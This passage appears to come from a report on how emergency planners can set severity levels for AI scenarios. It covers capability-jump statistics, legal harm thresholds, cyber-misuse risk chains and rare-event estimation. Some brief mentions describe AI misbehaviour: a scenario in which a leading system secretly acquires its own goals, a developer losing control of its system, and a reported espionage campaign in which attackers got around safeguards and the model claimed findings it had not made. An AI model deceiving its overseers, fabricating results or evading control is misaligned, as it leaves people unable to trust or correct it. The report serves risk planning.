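The middle level of 6.6 points is roughly the 94th percentile, not the 99th. This assumes that every step is an independent draw from one distribution, so the next has a 1 in 18 chance of being the largest yet. On the same assumption, there is an 84% chance that the true 99th percentile is higher than all 17 steps. The official would need 69 steps for an even chance of seeing at least one 1-in-100 step. Developers set eight records in the year to June 2026, and at that pace the 52 additional steps would take more than six years.

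This level is also less remote than it sounds, because new records are fairly frequent. If every step came from the same unchanging distribution, the chance that at least one of the next eight would beat the old maximum would be 8 in 25, or 32%. But the steps clearly don't. Both large steps came when OpenAI introduced a new kind of model, and no later step has exceeded 3.2 points. So 32% is probably too high for an ordinary year and too low for a year in which someone finds another new method. The official has no good way to tell which kind of year is coming.

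Measurement error makes the levels even less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, about as wide as the largest step in the record. That step was from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch fixes at 130 to anchor the scale, to o1-mini, whose interval is 133.0 to 138.0, so it may have been anywhere from 3 to 8 points. A plan that takes effect "if the index jumps by 6 points" could therefore start by mistake or fail to start when it should.

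Epoch also publishes a percentile that the official could use directly. It recalculates the scores 500 times from resampled data, refits the trend each time and adds the usual scatter of record models around the trend. For a record model released on 1 January 2027, the trend value is 170.0 and the 95th percentile is 176.4. The difference of 6.4 points is close to the worst step in the record, although that step is measured from the previous record score rather than from the trend.

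This percentile holds only if the trend continues. In December 2024, the older trend implied a score of about 134.3, with a 95th percentile of 139.2. But o1 scored 142.7, a level the trend would have reached about 16 months later, so a planner who used the 95th percentile would have written a scenario that was too mild. Against the newer trend, o1 looks like an ordinary release, only 1.6 points above the line, and a planner who looked only at the chart today might not notice that a jump had occurred. Nobody could have fitted the newer trend at the time, because it had only just begun.

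The third level, a 13-point jump, isn't based on a percentile, but events in 2024 show how it could happen. Between June and December the record rose from 130.0 to 142.7 in two steps. If OpenAI had withheld its September models and released only o1, outsiders would have seen a single step of 12.7 points. A company could withhold models for ordinary reasons, such as caution or a shortage of computing power. This doesn't establish how likely such a jump is, and the AI Futures Project warns that people tend to overestimate the probability of a future they have written out in detail. The official should label the level "judgement" and should not relabel it "1 in 100" later because the scenario has become familiar.

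### Task length and the choice of data

The same exercise with METR's time horizon gives a much wider range. In spring 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was about as far as its tasks could then measure. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows in a year by a factor of 2 raised to the power 365/*d*. The doubling time depends on which models the analyst includes:

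| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 16-hour horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 54 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 110 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 275 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the first row is less than a week and a half of skilled work and the last is nearly seven weeks. A company might let a model do the first without a manager's approval, but the last could be an entire project.

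The choice of percentile affects the scenario far less than the choice of start date for the data window. If models scatter around METR's trend as widely as they do around Epoch's, a model at the 95th percentile arrives about five and a half months early. At a doubling time of 131 days, that multiplies the horizon by 2.4. The 99th percentile would multiply it by about 3.4 if the scatter were normal. Switching from the longest data window to the shortest multiplies it by five.

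Recent data are more likely to reflect next year's pace, particularly since Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. But a short window contains few models, so one unusual release can change the slope, and a burst of fast progress may end. Averaging the windows would hide this disagreement. It seems better to use the longer 2023 window for the main level and the shorter 2024 window for the severe one, and to write the reason beside each.

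METR has since had to change the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. A planner who sets a level in hours should therefore specify the kind of work.

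### Would last year's severe level have been enough?

A planner can test these methods by imagining using them a year earlier. In February 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. The three doubling times would have given forecasts of 3.4, 6.9 and 17 hours for February 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the actual figure at 12 hours. Only the forecast from the shortest window would have been high enough, and a planner in early 2025 had barely a year of data in that window. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%, but even a figure a fifth lower would be well above 6.9 hours.

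The index gives a better result. From March 2023 to April 2025 the record rose by about 10 points a year, to 147.1. Adding another year at that rate and a 6.6-point jump gives a severe level of about 164 for April 2026, and the best model scored 161.7. With the slower 6-point trend, the level would have been about 160, which is slightly too low. This test makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it uses scores that Epoch calculated later.

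However, a hospital could pass a test based on a general index and still be unprepared for a jump in one ability, such as hacking. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two models had exceeded its trends for cyber ability. Epoch's index showed nothing unusual at the time. GPT-5.5 Pro, which set the index's record in April, was 1.6 points above the trend and well inside the 90% band. Epoch's table has no entry for the Mythos preview. A planner who assumed in 2025 that cyber ability would follow its trend would have underestimated it, and one who added a margin for a general jump would have had no particular reason to apply it to hacking.

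This jump seems to have had practical effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had spiked after Mythos. Disclosures help defenders, since a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, but each one also creates work for whoever maintains the software. A hospital with a small IT team could fall behind without anyone attacking it.

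ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case because planners could not have set a level for it in 2025, before the test existed. The test places a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A planner who set a level in March by adding a few points to 0.5% would have set it far too low.

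Test scores often rise this way, slowly while every model fails and quickly once some begin to make progress. So a rise of 62 points does not mean that AI became 125 times more capable. Opus 5, the model that reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3, scored 161.6 on Epoch's broader index, slightly below the record Fable 5 had set in June, so it was not a jump by that measure.

A change in setup can matter as much as a new model. Astra scored 99.9% when testers let it keep its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The standard test removes that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies can be compared on equal terms. A jump scenario could therefore begin with new software written around a model already on sale, and officials who rely on testing new models before release would get no warning.

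The Mythos preview also led to a meeting that few capability scales would have helped anyone predict. The Insider reported in April 2026 that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, had urgently met the heads of the largest American banks because Anthropic had released a model that it described as highly capable at finding software flaws. A severe level set in 2025 might have matched the model's general ability, but it would have helped the banks only if somebody had used it to decide who would call the meeting, what to ask Anthropic for and which systems the banks would repair first. Bessent and Powell met the banks after the announcement, so a scenario that gave them two months' warning would have been too easy, however capable its model was.

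### Benchmark jumps and practical jumps

These levels are arguably too harsh. Since o1, the index has climbed in a fairly straight line, with no step above 3.2 points, even though scores on individual tests have jumped. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, is typical. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it scored 64.9% on a test of robot control, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, but rose much less on a difficult programming test, from 56.3% to 69.9%. If planners counted the largest gain in each announcement as a capability jump, they would record one every few weeks.

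Useful work seems to improve less than scores. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models are 7.5 points apart on Epoch's index, so a jump larger than the worst step in the record made people less than twice as fast. This was a small-scale trial of the method on one task, and it doesn't show what either model could do alone.

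Other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

This evidence should lower the level more for scenarios about office work than for those about hacking, where the gap between benchmark and practice is probably smaller. An employee has to understand what a manager wants, notice when a result looks odd and get the work right most of the time. A criminal can try to break into a thousand hospitals, needs to succeed at only one, and can tell from each attempt whether it worked. Companies can also train models more easily on tasks with results that a computer can check, which is why coding has improved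 faster than judgement. The official could reasonably assume that a 7-point jump changes little in the first month of a scenario about hospital administration, but it would be reckless to assume the same for the attack on hospital computers.

### How official exercises choose

The UK government's main AI scenarios describe possible futures as a whole rather than sudden jumps in capability. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science wrote with AISI and the government's technology department, sets out five. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" and continues at about its present pace in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". These last two differ mainly in what happens to workers and international cooperation. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system has secretly acquired goals of its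 own.

The method dates from 2023. Officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties, such as capability and safety, and described two extreme outcomes for each. Taking one outcome for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. They discarded the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, officials separated job losses from adoption to make six uncertainties, rewrote the evidence and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The two slow scenarios score 1 for capability, which still means AI much more capable than today's, and Take-Off scores 5.

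The office gives no likelihoods for its worlds and says that estimating them was outside its scope. This is defensible because departments will use the worlds for different purposes, and false precision would be worse than no estimate. But each department must then decide for itself how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a given, so it dropped both slow worlds and tested its policies against the other three. In effect, it set a severity level by choosing scenarios instead of a percentile.

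On METR's scale, the middle worlds are also milder than they look. In them, AI can by 2030 complete technical tasks that could take a person a month or longer. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a working month by about April 2028 at the slowest of the three doubling times, and by January 2027 at the fastest. The Government Office for Science warns against such simple extrapolation, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Its worlds also require AI to succeed far more often than half the time. Both are fair reasons to expect a later date, but an official who wants a severe case should not take it from the middle of the set.

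The official can turn a world into a jump scenario by imposing a shock on it, as the office recommends. The office suggests three kinds of shock: a policy fails, a trend stops or something unexpected happens. Slow Burn may be the most revealing world to start with. The office notes that slow progress could leave institutions more surprised by a later breakthrough, since they would have had years to conclude that they did not need a plan. In Take-Off, the US government uses each new system first, a few close allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. An official in London could ask what the hospitals would do in the months when only the US government had the model that could find their weaknesses.

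The Centre for Future Generations used a similar method. Its nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations, and it used judgement to reduce these to about ten types of future. It also defined a very severe jump, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of the nine questions because it reasoned that the jump would mainly make misaligned AI more likely. That may be right for a long-term strategy, but an emergency planner has to deal with the speed itself, because a government with a month to respond has different options from one with three years.

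The Bank of England has not yet decided whether to set a level. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed person who said AI is among the options for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. Others said there were alternatives and nobody had made a decision. Regulators' worries include a collapse in the price of AI companies, new models that expose weak cyber defences, and trading agents that all sell at once.

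These worries need different scenarios. Share prices could collapse because AI disappoints investors, as in the Bank's current exercise on private markets, while the cyber threat grows because AI exceeds expectations. But a capability jump could also hurt markets. The Insider reports that news of fast AI progress contributed to a sell-off in technology shares early in 2026, because investors feared that AI would ruin some companies' business models. The Bank could use past crashes to set the size of such a fall, but it has no comparable history for estimating how many banks would be offline at once.

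## Setting the level for a misuse scenario

The official can measure the severity of the other scenario, the criminal gang's attack on hospitals, on familiar scales such as deaths, money or days without records. Choosing a point on those scales is harder. The official might be tempted to copy one of the numbers that lawmakers and AI companies have published for severe harm from AI.

### Harm thresholds in law and company policy

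California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm from a single incident would exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, though later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident".

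Other scales have several grades. China's 2025 guide to emergencies in generative AI services has four, the usual number in Chinese emergency planning. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The test grades harm on five levels, with the same names as in the 272-expert Delphi study, and escalates an incident if any one type of harm reaches the fourth level, "severe".

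The table shows where two invented attacks fall on these scales, assuming each meets all the conditions that don't concern size. It uses the Delphi study's definitions for the proposal by Gomez and colleagues.

| Scale | Minimum harm | 20 deaths and $600 million | 200 deaths and $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death | Above | Above |
| Gomez and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | Escalate (level 4) | Escalate (level 5) |
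| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Below | Above |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 people or $1 billion | Below | Above |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Below | Below |

The numbers differ so much because they serve different purposes. The EU uses its threshold to decide when a company must report an incident, while OpenAI uses its own to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to track before an incident happens. Neither threshold was designed for planning decisions such as how many paper forms a hospital should print.

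The other conditions can matter more than size. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that directs its model closely could kill 500 people without meeting the definition. The law also counts each incident separately. If a gang attacks 100 hospitals one after another and each loses $15 million, the health service loses $1.5 billion, but no single attack comes near the $1 billion threshold. Gomez and colleagues would add up related incidents that share a cause and occur within a window of roughly 30 to 90 days.

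A threshold that triggers a legal duty is therefore a poor planning level. It has no stated likelihood and no upper limit, since 51 deaths and 50,000 deaths both exceed California's threshold. It also doesn't specify how quickly people die. A hospital would need different staff and equipment if 51 people died in one afternoon than if they died over six weeks.

Thresholds are still useful for testing whether people notice their duties. The official could run the exercise once with 45 people seriously hurt and once with 55, and see whether anyone asks what the law now requires. Starting the exercise before anyone has counted the casualties is better still. Gomez and colleagues point out that an AI developer may see a dangerous event, such as the theft of a model, long before it can confirm that anyone was harmed. They would therefore immediately escalate three kinds of event: expert-level help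 with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model, and a developer's loss of control over its system.

They also applied their test to ten real incidents. Five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no action. One of the last three was an alleged poison plot in India, which failed the test because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Hospital managers would probably face the same doubt in the first week of an attack, so the scenario shouldn't open with a message announcing that the gang used AI.

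### Removing the luck from a past attack

Earlier attacks give the official a better starting point, particularly if luck limited the damage. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread between computers on their own and destroy or lock data. They estimate that their two main examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that worst-case versions of both could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

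Halstead and Righetti reach the higher figure by imagining the same attacks without the features that limited them. They argue that modest changes to either program would have removed these limits. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch", which stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's designers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine, although the malware spread worldwide anyway.

These figures are all uncertain. Victims have reasons to hide their losses, and analysts disagree about whether to count the losses of a victim's customers. The White House reportedly also put the cost of NotPetya at about $10 billion, but the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated in 2017 that WannaCry could cost $4 billion, four times Halstead and Righetti's figure. The worst case is even less certain because nobody has observed it. Halstead and Righetti describe their estimates as order-of-magnitude guides,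 so a planner should treat an estimate of $100 billion as compatible with actual losses of $30 billion or $300 billion.

The WannaCry upgrade is also more plausible than the NotPetya one. WannaCry's kill switch was a mistake that the next attacker could avoid. NotPetya's limit was part of the attackers' aim, so removing it requires an attacker who wants damage everywhere, or at least doesn't mind it, and there may be few of those with the necessary skill.

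One objection to this method is that it removes only the defenders' good luck, when they had bad luck too. Both attacks relied on powerful tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and somebody had leaked, which Halstead and Righetti call an unusual natural experiment. Without the leak, there might have been no WannaCry to upgrade. This is a good reason not to treat the upgraded attack as typical, but a stress scenario isn't supposed to be typical. The official should write down which piece of luck the scenario removes and admit that its probability is unknown.

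The multiplier for cost does not apply to other measures of severity. WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office, and the health service treated it as a major incident for a week. In Halstead and Righetti's worst case the cost rises about a hundredfold, but the number of English trusts affected could only triple before it included all of them. The rest of the increase would have to come from longer outages, permanent loss of data, and victims in other industries and countries.

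The official could reasonably write two levels from this history. The first repeats WannaCry, with a third of trusts affected for a week. The second removes the kill switch and assumes that no patch for the software flaw exists yet, whereas Microsoft had released one two months before WannaCry. A defensible second level would have two-thirds of trusts affected for three weeks. Both numbers are judgements, because the history is much stronger evidence that the disruption would be worse than of how much worse it would be.

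Halstead and Righetti also tried to estimate how AI would change the odds. The hardest part of building such a worm is finding what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that works without anyone clicking anything and gives the attacker extensive control. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop one in three months. They also assumed the AI model had open weights and no safeguards.

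Under those assumptions, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of expected annual damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A simpler model, which counted only the first major attack, implied an increase of roughly $1–10 billion a year. Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and just four of the 17 in the second wave were cybersecurity experts. The survey shows how far one capability might shift the risk, but we can't derive a 95th percentile from it.

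The median expert expected AI to reach this capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Mythos model was much better at developing exploits and arrived after most of the survey work. They had not studied Mythos in depth, but found it hard to rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would already qualify.

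### Multiplying a chain

Some kinds of misuse have no suitable past attack to upgrade. A planner can instead break the harm into parts and multiply them:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has published the most developed version of this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. These range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying on defence companies by states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large businesses and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

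For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimate the four factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They use police and industry data, past cases and an expert reviewer. To test one reviewer, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

An attack works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. Suppose an attack has six steps, five with an 80% chance of success and one with a 5% chance. The whole attack then succeeds about 1.6% of the time. If AI raises one of the easy steps from 80% to 95%, the total rises only to 1.9%, but if it raises the hard step from 5% to 50%, the total rises to 16%. A planner who knows which step is hard therefore knows which AI capability to watch.

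To account for AI, the researchers ask experts to estimate each factor, assuming that attackers have full use of an AI model and that a given test problem is the hardest it can solve. The problems come from two standard sets of hacking tests. The experts follow the IDEA protocol used in the reef study.

This takes a great deal of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses and could require up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had an AI model play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', by as much as 70%. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated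 experts' estimate.

The results suggest that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine cases. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large businesses. One explanation was that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average by cutting off the high values. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the fall in these two cases shows why. The list of factors is more useful to the official than the values SaferAI assigned to them.

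### How uncertainty passes through the chain

SaferAI combines the estimates by simulation. A computer fits a curve to each expert's range for every factor. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of expected yearly harm that weights the experts' forecasts equally. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism, which would average out if each value came from a different expert.

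Simulation also avoids the mistake of multiplying 95th percentiles together. Suppose each of the four factors has a 5% chance of being more than twice its middle estimate. If the errors are independent and each factor follows a lognormal distribution, the product has a 5% chance of being more than four times its middle estimate. Multiplying the four high values gives 16 times the middle estimate, which the product has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding. The errors may not be independent, though. If attacks succeed more often than expected, more people will probably try them, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link.

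A more serious problem for planners is that the distribution describes *expected* harm, the average over all the attacks that might happen. Its 95th percentile shows how high that average could be given the experts' uncertainty, not how bad the worst attack in 20 years would be.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 20 gangs each make five attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, so two attacks succeed in an average year. In one version, every success costs £4.8 million. In another, 90% of successes cost £1 million, 9% cost £10 million and 1% cost £300 million, which also averages £4.8 million.

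| Harm per successful attack | Gangs | Expected yearly harm | Harm in a 1-in-100 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always £4.8 million | 20 | £9.6 million | £29 million |
| Always £4.8 million | 40 | £19.2 million | £43 million |
| Usually £1 million, rarely £300 million | 20 | £9.6 million | £302 million |
| Usually £1 million, rarely £300 million | 40 | £19.2 million | £312 million |
| Usually £1 million, rarely £3 billion | 20 | £63.6 million | £3 billion |

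The first and third rows have the same four averages and the same expected harm, but the bad year is ten times worse in the third. How bad that year is depends almost entirely on the size of the rare attack, and doubling the number of gangs hardly changes it. Doubling the number of gangs does make a £300 million attack about twice as frequent, from roughly one year in 50 to one in 25, which matters a lot for a budget but less for deciding what a hospital must be able to survive.

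This seems to conflict with SaferAI's own finding that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk. But that finding is about uncertainty in the average, and doubling any factor doubles the average. Murray and colleagues write that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and they add in the companion paper that their method therefore probably underestimates total risk. In both papers, they recommend modelling the tail separately.

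The official can do this by asking the experts two questions about harm instead of one. The first is how much harm a typical successful attack would do. The second is how much harm the worst of 100 successful attacks would do, and what would have to go wrong for that to happen. The tail exponent from past losses could serve as a check on the second answer, but the official needs the experts' account of what goes wrong for the scenario.

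### What is known about AI's contribution

The chain requires evidence of how much AI helps attackers, and there is little of it. In the only randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology, run in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

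The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help. The percentages represent four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly erased the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

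Even a larger trial with new models would not establish how severe the worst attacks could be. It could improve the estimate of one factor, the chance that a novice succeeds at certain tasks. The worst biological attack would more likely involve a trained person or a well-funded group, and its harm would depend on how the disease spread and how quickly health services responded. A trial can't safely measure any of these things.

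Real attacks provide some evidence of how severe a misuse scenario should be. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into only a few of them. According to the company, AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. The company also reported that the model sometimes claimed to have found information that it hadn't.

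The campaign shows that capable attackers want to use AI and can get around a company's safeguards. It suggests raising the number of attempts per attacker in the chain, because each attempt took less human work. It is almost no help in estimating harm per success, because the group was stealing information and spies usually prefer to go unnoticed, whereas the official is worried about a gang that shuts hospitals down. Anthropic could also report only what it had detected. It would find no trace of an attacker who ran an open-weight model on private computers, so the worst cases may be the least likely to appear in such reports.

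### Attackers who read the plan

Attackers change their targets and methods in response to defenses, which floods don't do, so past frequencies are a worse guide to misuse than to most other emergencies. Even the UK government's two-year window for deliberate attacks may be too long for cybercrime. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both locking and stealing its victims' data, which now increasingly just steals it. A hospital with excellent backups could restore locked data, but the backups wouldn't protect it against theft.

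How often an attack happens can also depend on the defences against it. According to Halstead and Righetti, between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then put such attacks beyond most individuals, and states carried out the recent major ones. A low count of recent attacks by individuals is therefore weak evidence that few people want to carry them out. It is at least as likely that many want to but can't, in which case AI could bring such attacks back.

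Suppose gangs have attacked hospitals directly 80% of the time, at a cost of £10 million per attack, and through a software supplier 20% of the time, at £6 million. The average attack costs £9.2 million. A new plan cuts the cost of a direct attack to £3 million. If the gangs carried on as before, the average would fall to £3.6 million. But if they wanted to cause as much disruption as possible, they would all switch to the supplier, and the average would fall only to £6 million. The plan would then save £3.2 million per attack, rather than the £5.6 million estimated from past behaviour. SaferAI's models have a related gap, because they don't include new defences that organisations may adopt in response to AI.

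Even if attackers can adapt to anything, their aims and budgets give the official a basis for setting a level. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, from a hobbyist with about $1,000 to spend on an attack to a state organisation with 1,000 staff and $1 billion. They estimate that an elite exploit costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million to develop, which rules out hobbyists and most professionals who work alone. A ransom gang also wants to be paid, so it has some reason to leave the data recoverable. A scenario in which ten criminals permanently destroy every hospital record in the country would not fit their budget or their aim of being paid.

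These limits are weaker than they look. The median expert gave a team of ten experienced hackers, probably the closest match to the official's gang, a 1% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit within a year, while the median superforecaster gave it 25%. AI could also lower the cost directly. Respondents estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone. If AI let a quarter of them develop elite exploits, 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain an ability that few outside governments and specialist companies now have.

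Attackers' aims limit what they try to do, but an attack can cause more harm than they intended. NotPetya's designers targeted Ukraine, and the malware caused severe damage around the world. The official should therefore use the gang's aim to choose the target and the method of extortion, but set the level of harm by how far the attack could spread if the gang misjudged it.

The official can give the hospital plan to a few security specialists who didn't write it. The specialists play attackers who want to be paid and have $1 million, ten people and the best available AI model, and they choose the target. The harm they could plausibly cause within those limits becomes the severe level. The official repeats the exercise when a much stronger model comes out or the plan changes. This method assumes that a person chose to attack, so it would miss unauthorised attacks by AI agents.

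## When the risk has no track record

Specialists who play the attackers can draw on earlier ransomware cases, but the most severe AI scenarios have no precedent. No AI system has yet caused a thousand deaths in a single event, whether acting alone or under someone's direction. A minister might therefore ask why the plan should cover such an event.

### What an empty record allows

If catastrophes happen at random, at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). A planner can use this formula to set an upper limit on the rate after *T* years without a catastrophe. If the planner rules out rates that would make such a record less than 5% likely, the limit is the λ at which e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, which is about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

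OpenAI released GPT-4 about 3.7 years ago, so the record since then is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 / 3.7 = 0.8 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 55%. To support a claim that the event happens less than once in 200 years, the official would need 3 / 0.005 = 600 years without one.

Hardly anybody thinks the rate is as high as 0.8, and the calculation gives no reason to. It only shows how little the record rules out:

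| True yearly rate | Chance of 3.7 quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 30 |
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 300 |
| 1 in 200 | 98% | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 3,000 |

Suppose one expert believes the rate is 1 in 10 and another believes it is 1 in 200. The quiet years had a 69% chance of occurring under the first rate and a 98% chance under the second. That ratio, about 1.4 to 1, should barely change the view of anyone who had a reason for holding it.

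Counting each AI model separately doesn't lower the limit for the world. If companies had run 100 advanced models for the whole period, the record would be 370 model-years and the limit would fall to 0.8% a year per model, but across 100 models that is still 0.8 a year.

A Bayesian analysis produces an estimate even when no event has occurred, because it combines the record with a starting belief, called a prior. The usual prior for a rate is a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate parameter *b*, which is roughly like having already seen *a* events in *b* years. After *T* years without an event, the average estimate is *a* / (*b* + *T*) events per year.

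| Prior | *a* | *b* | Estimate after 3.7 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uninformative | 0.5 | Near 0 | 0.14 a year |
| Nearly uninformative | 1 | Near 0 | 0.27 a year |
| Like one event in 10 years | 1 | 10 | 0.073 a year |
| Like one event in 200 years | 1 | 200 | 0.0049 a year |

The first two priors are both common ways to express ignorance, but one produces an estimate twice as large as the other. The second and fourth estimates differ by a factor of about 55, even though they use the same record. Reporting the last row as "about 1 in 200, updated on the evidence" would be accurate but misleading, because that estimate comes almost entirely from the prior.

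### A process that keeps changing

These calculations generously assume a constant rate. Since February 2025, the best AI model's time horizon has risen from about one hour to at least 16 hours. If the official counts only the period since the 16-hour models appeared, the record shrinks to about seven months and the limit rises to about five catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing.

Ignoring all the older years is probably too strict, because some dangers carry over from one model to the next. A compromise is to assume the rate has changed steadily. If it has doubled every year since GPT-4, the 95% limit on today's rate is about 2.2 a year. If it has halved every year, perhaps because safeguards improved faster than capabilities, the limit is 0.17 a year. The two limits differ by a factor of 13, and a record with no events fits both assumptions equally well.

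Many risks change over time. Engineers who estimate floods in a warming climate can't treat the 1950s as a fair sample, but they have a physical theory of how warmer air carries more water, so they can adjust the old figures. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why such adjustments are harder for AI. Developers change a model's behaviour through further training and new releases, and the model may itself develop ways to fail that nobody listed. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs. Average time between failures, the usual engineering measure, has no stable meaning for such a system.

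### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A planner without a record can try to calculate the risk from theory instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

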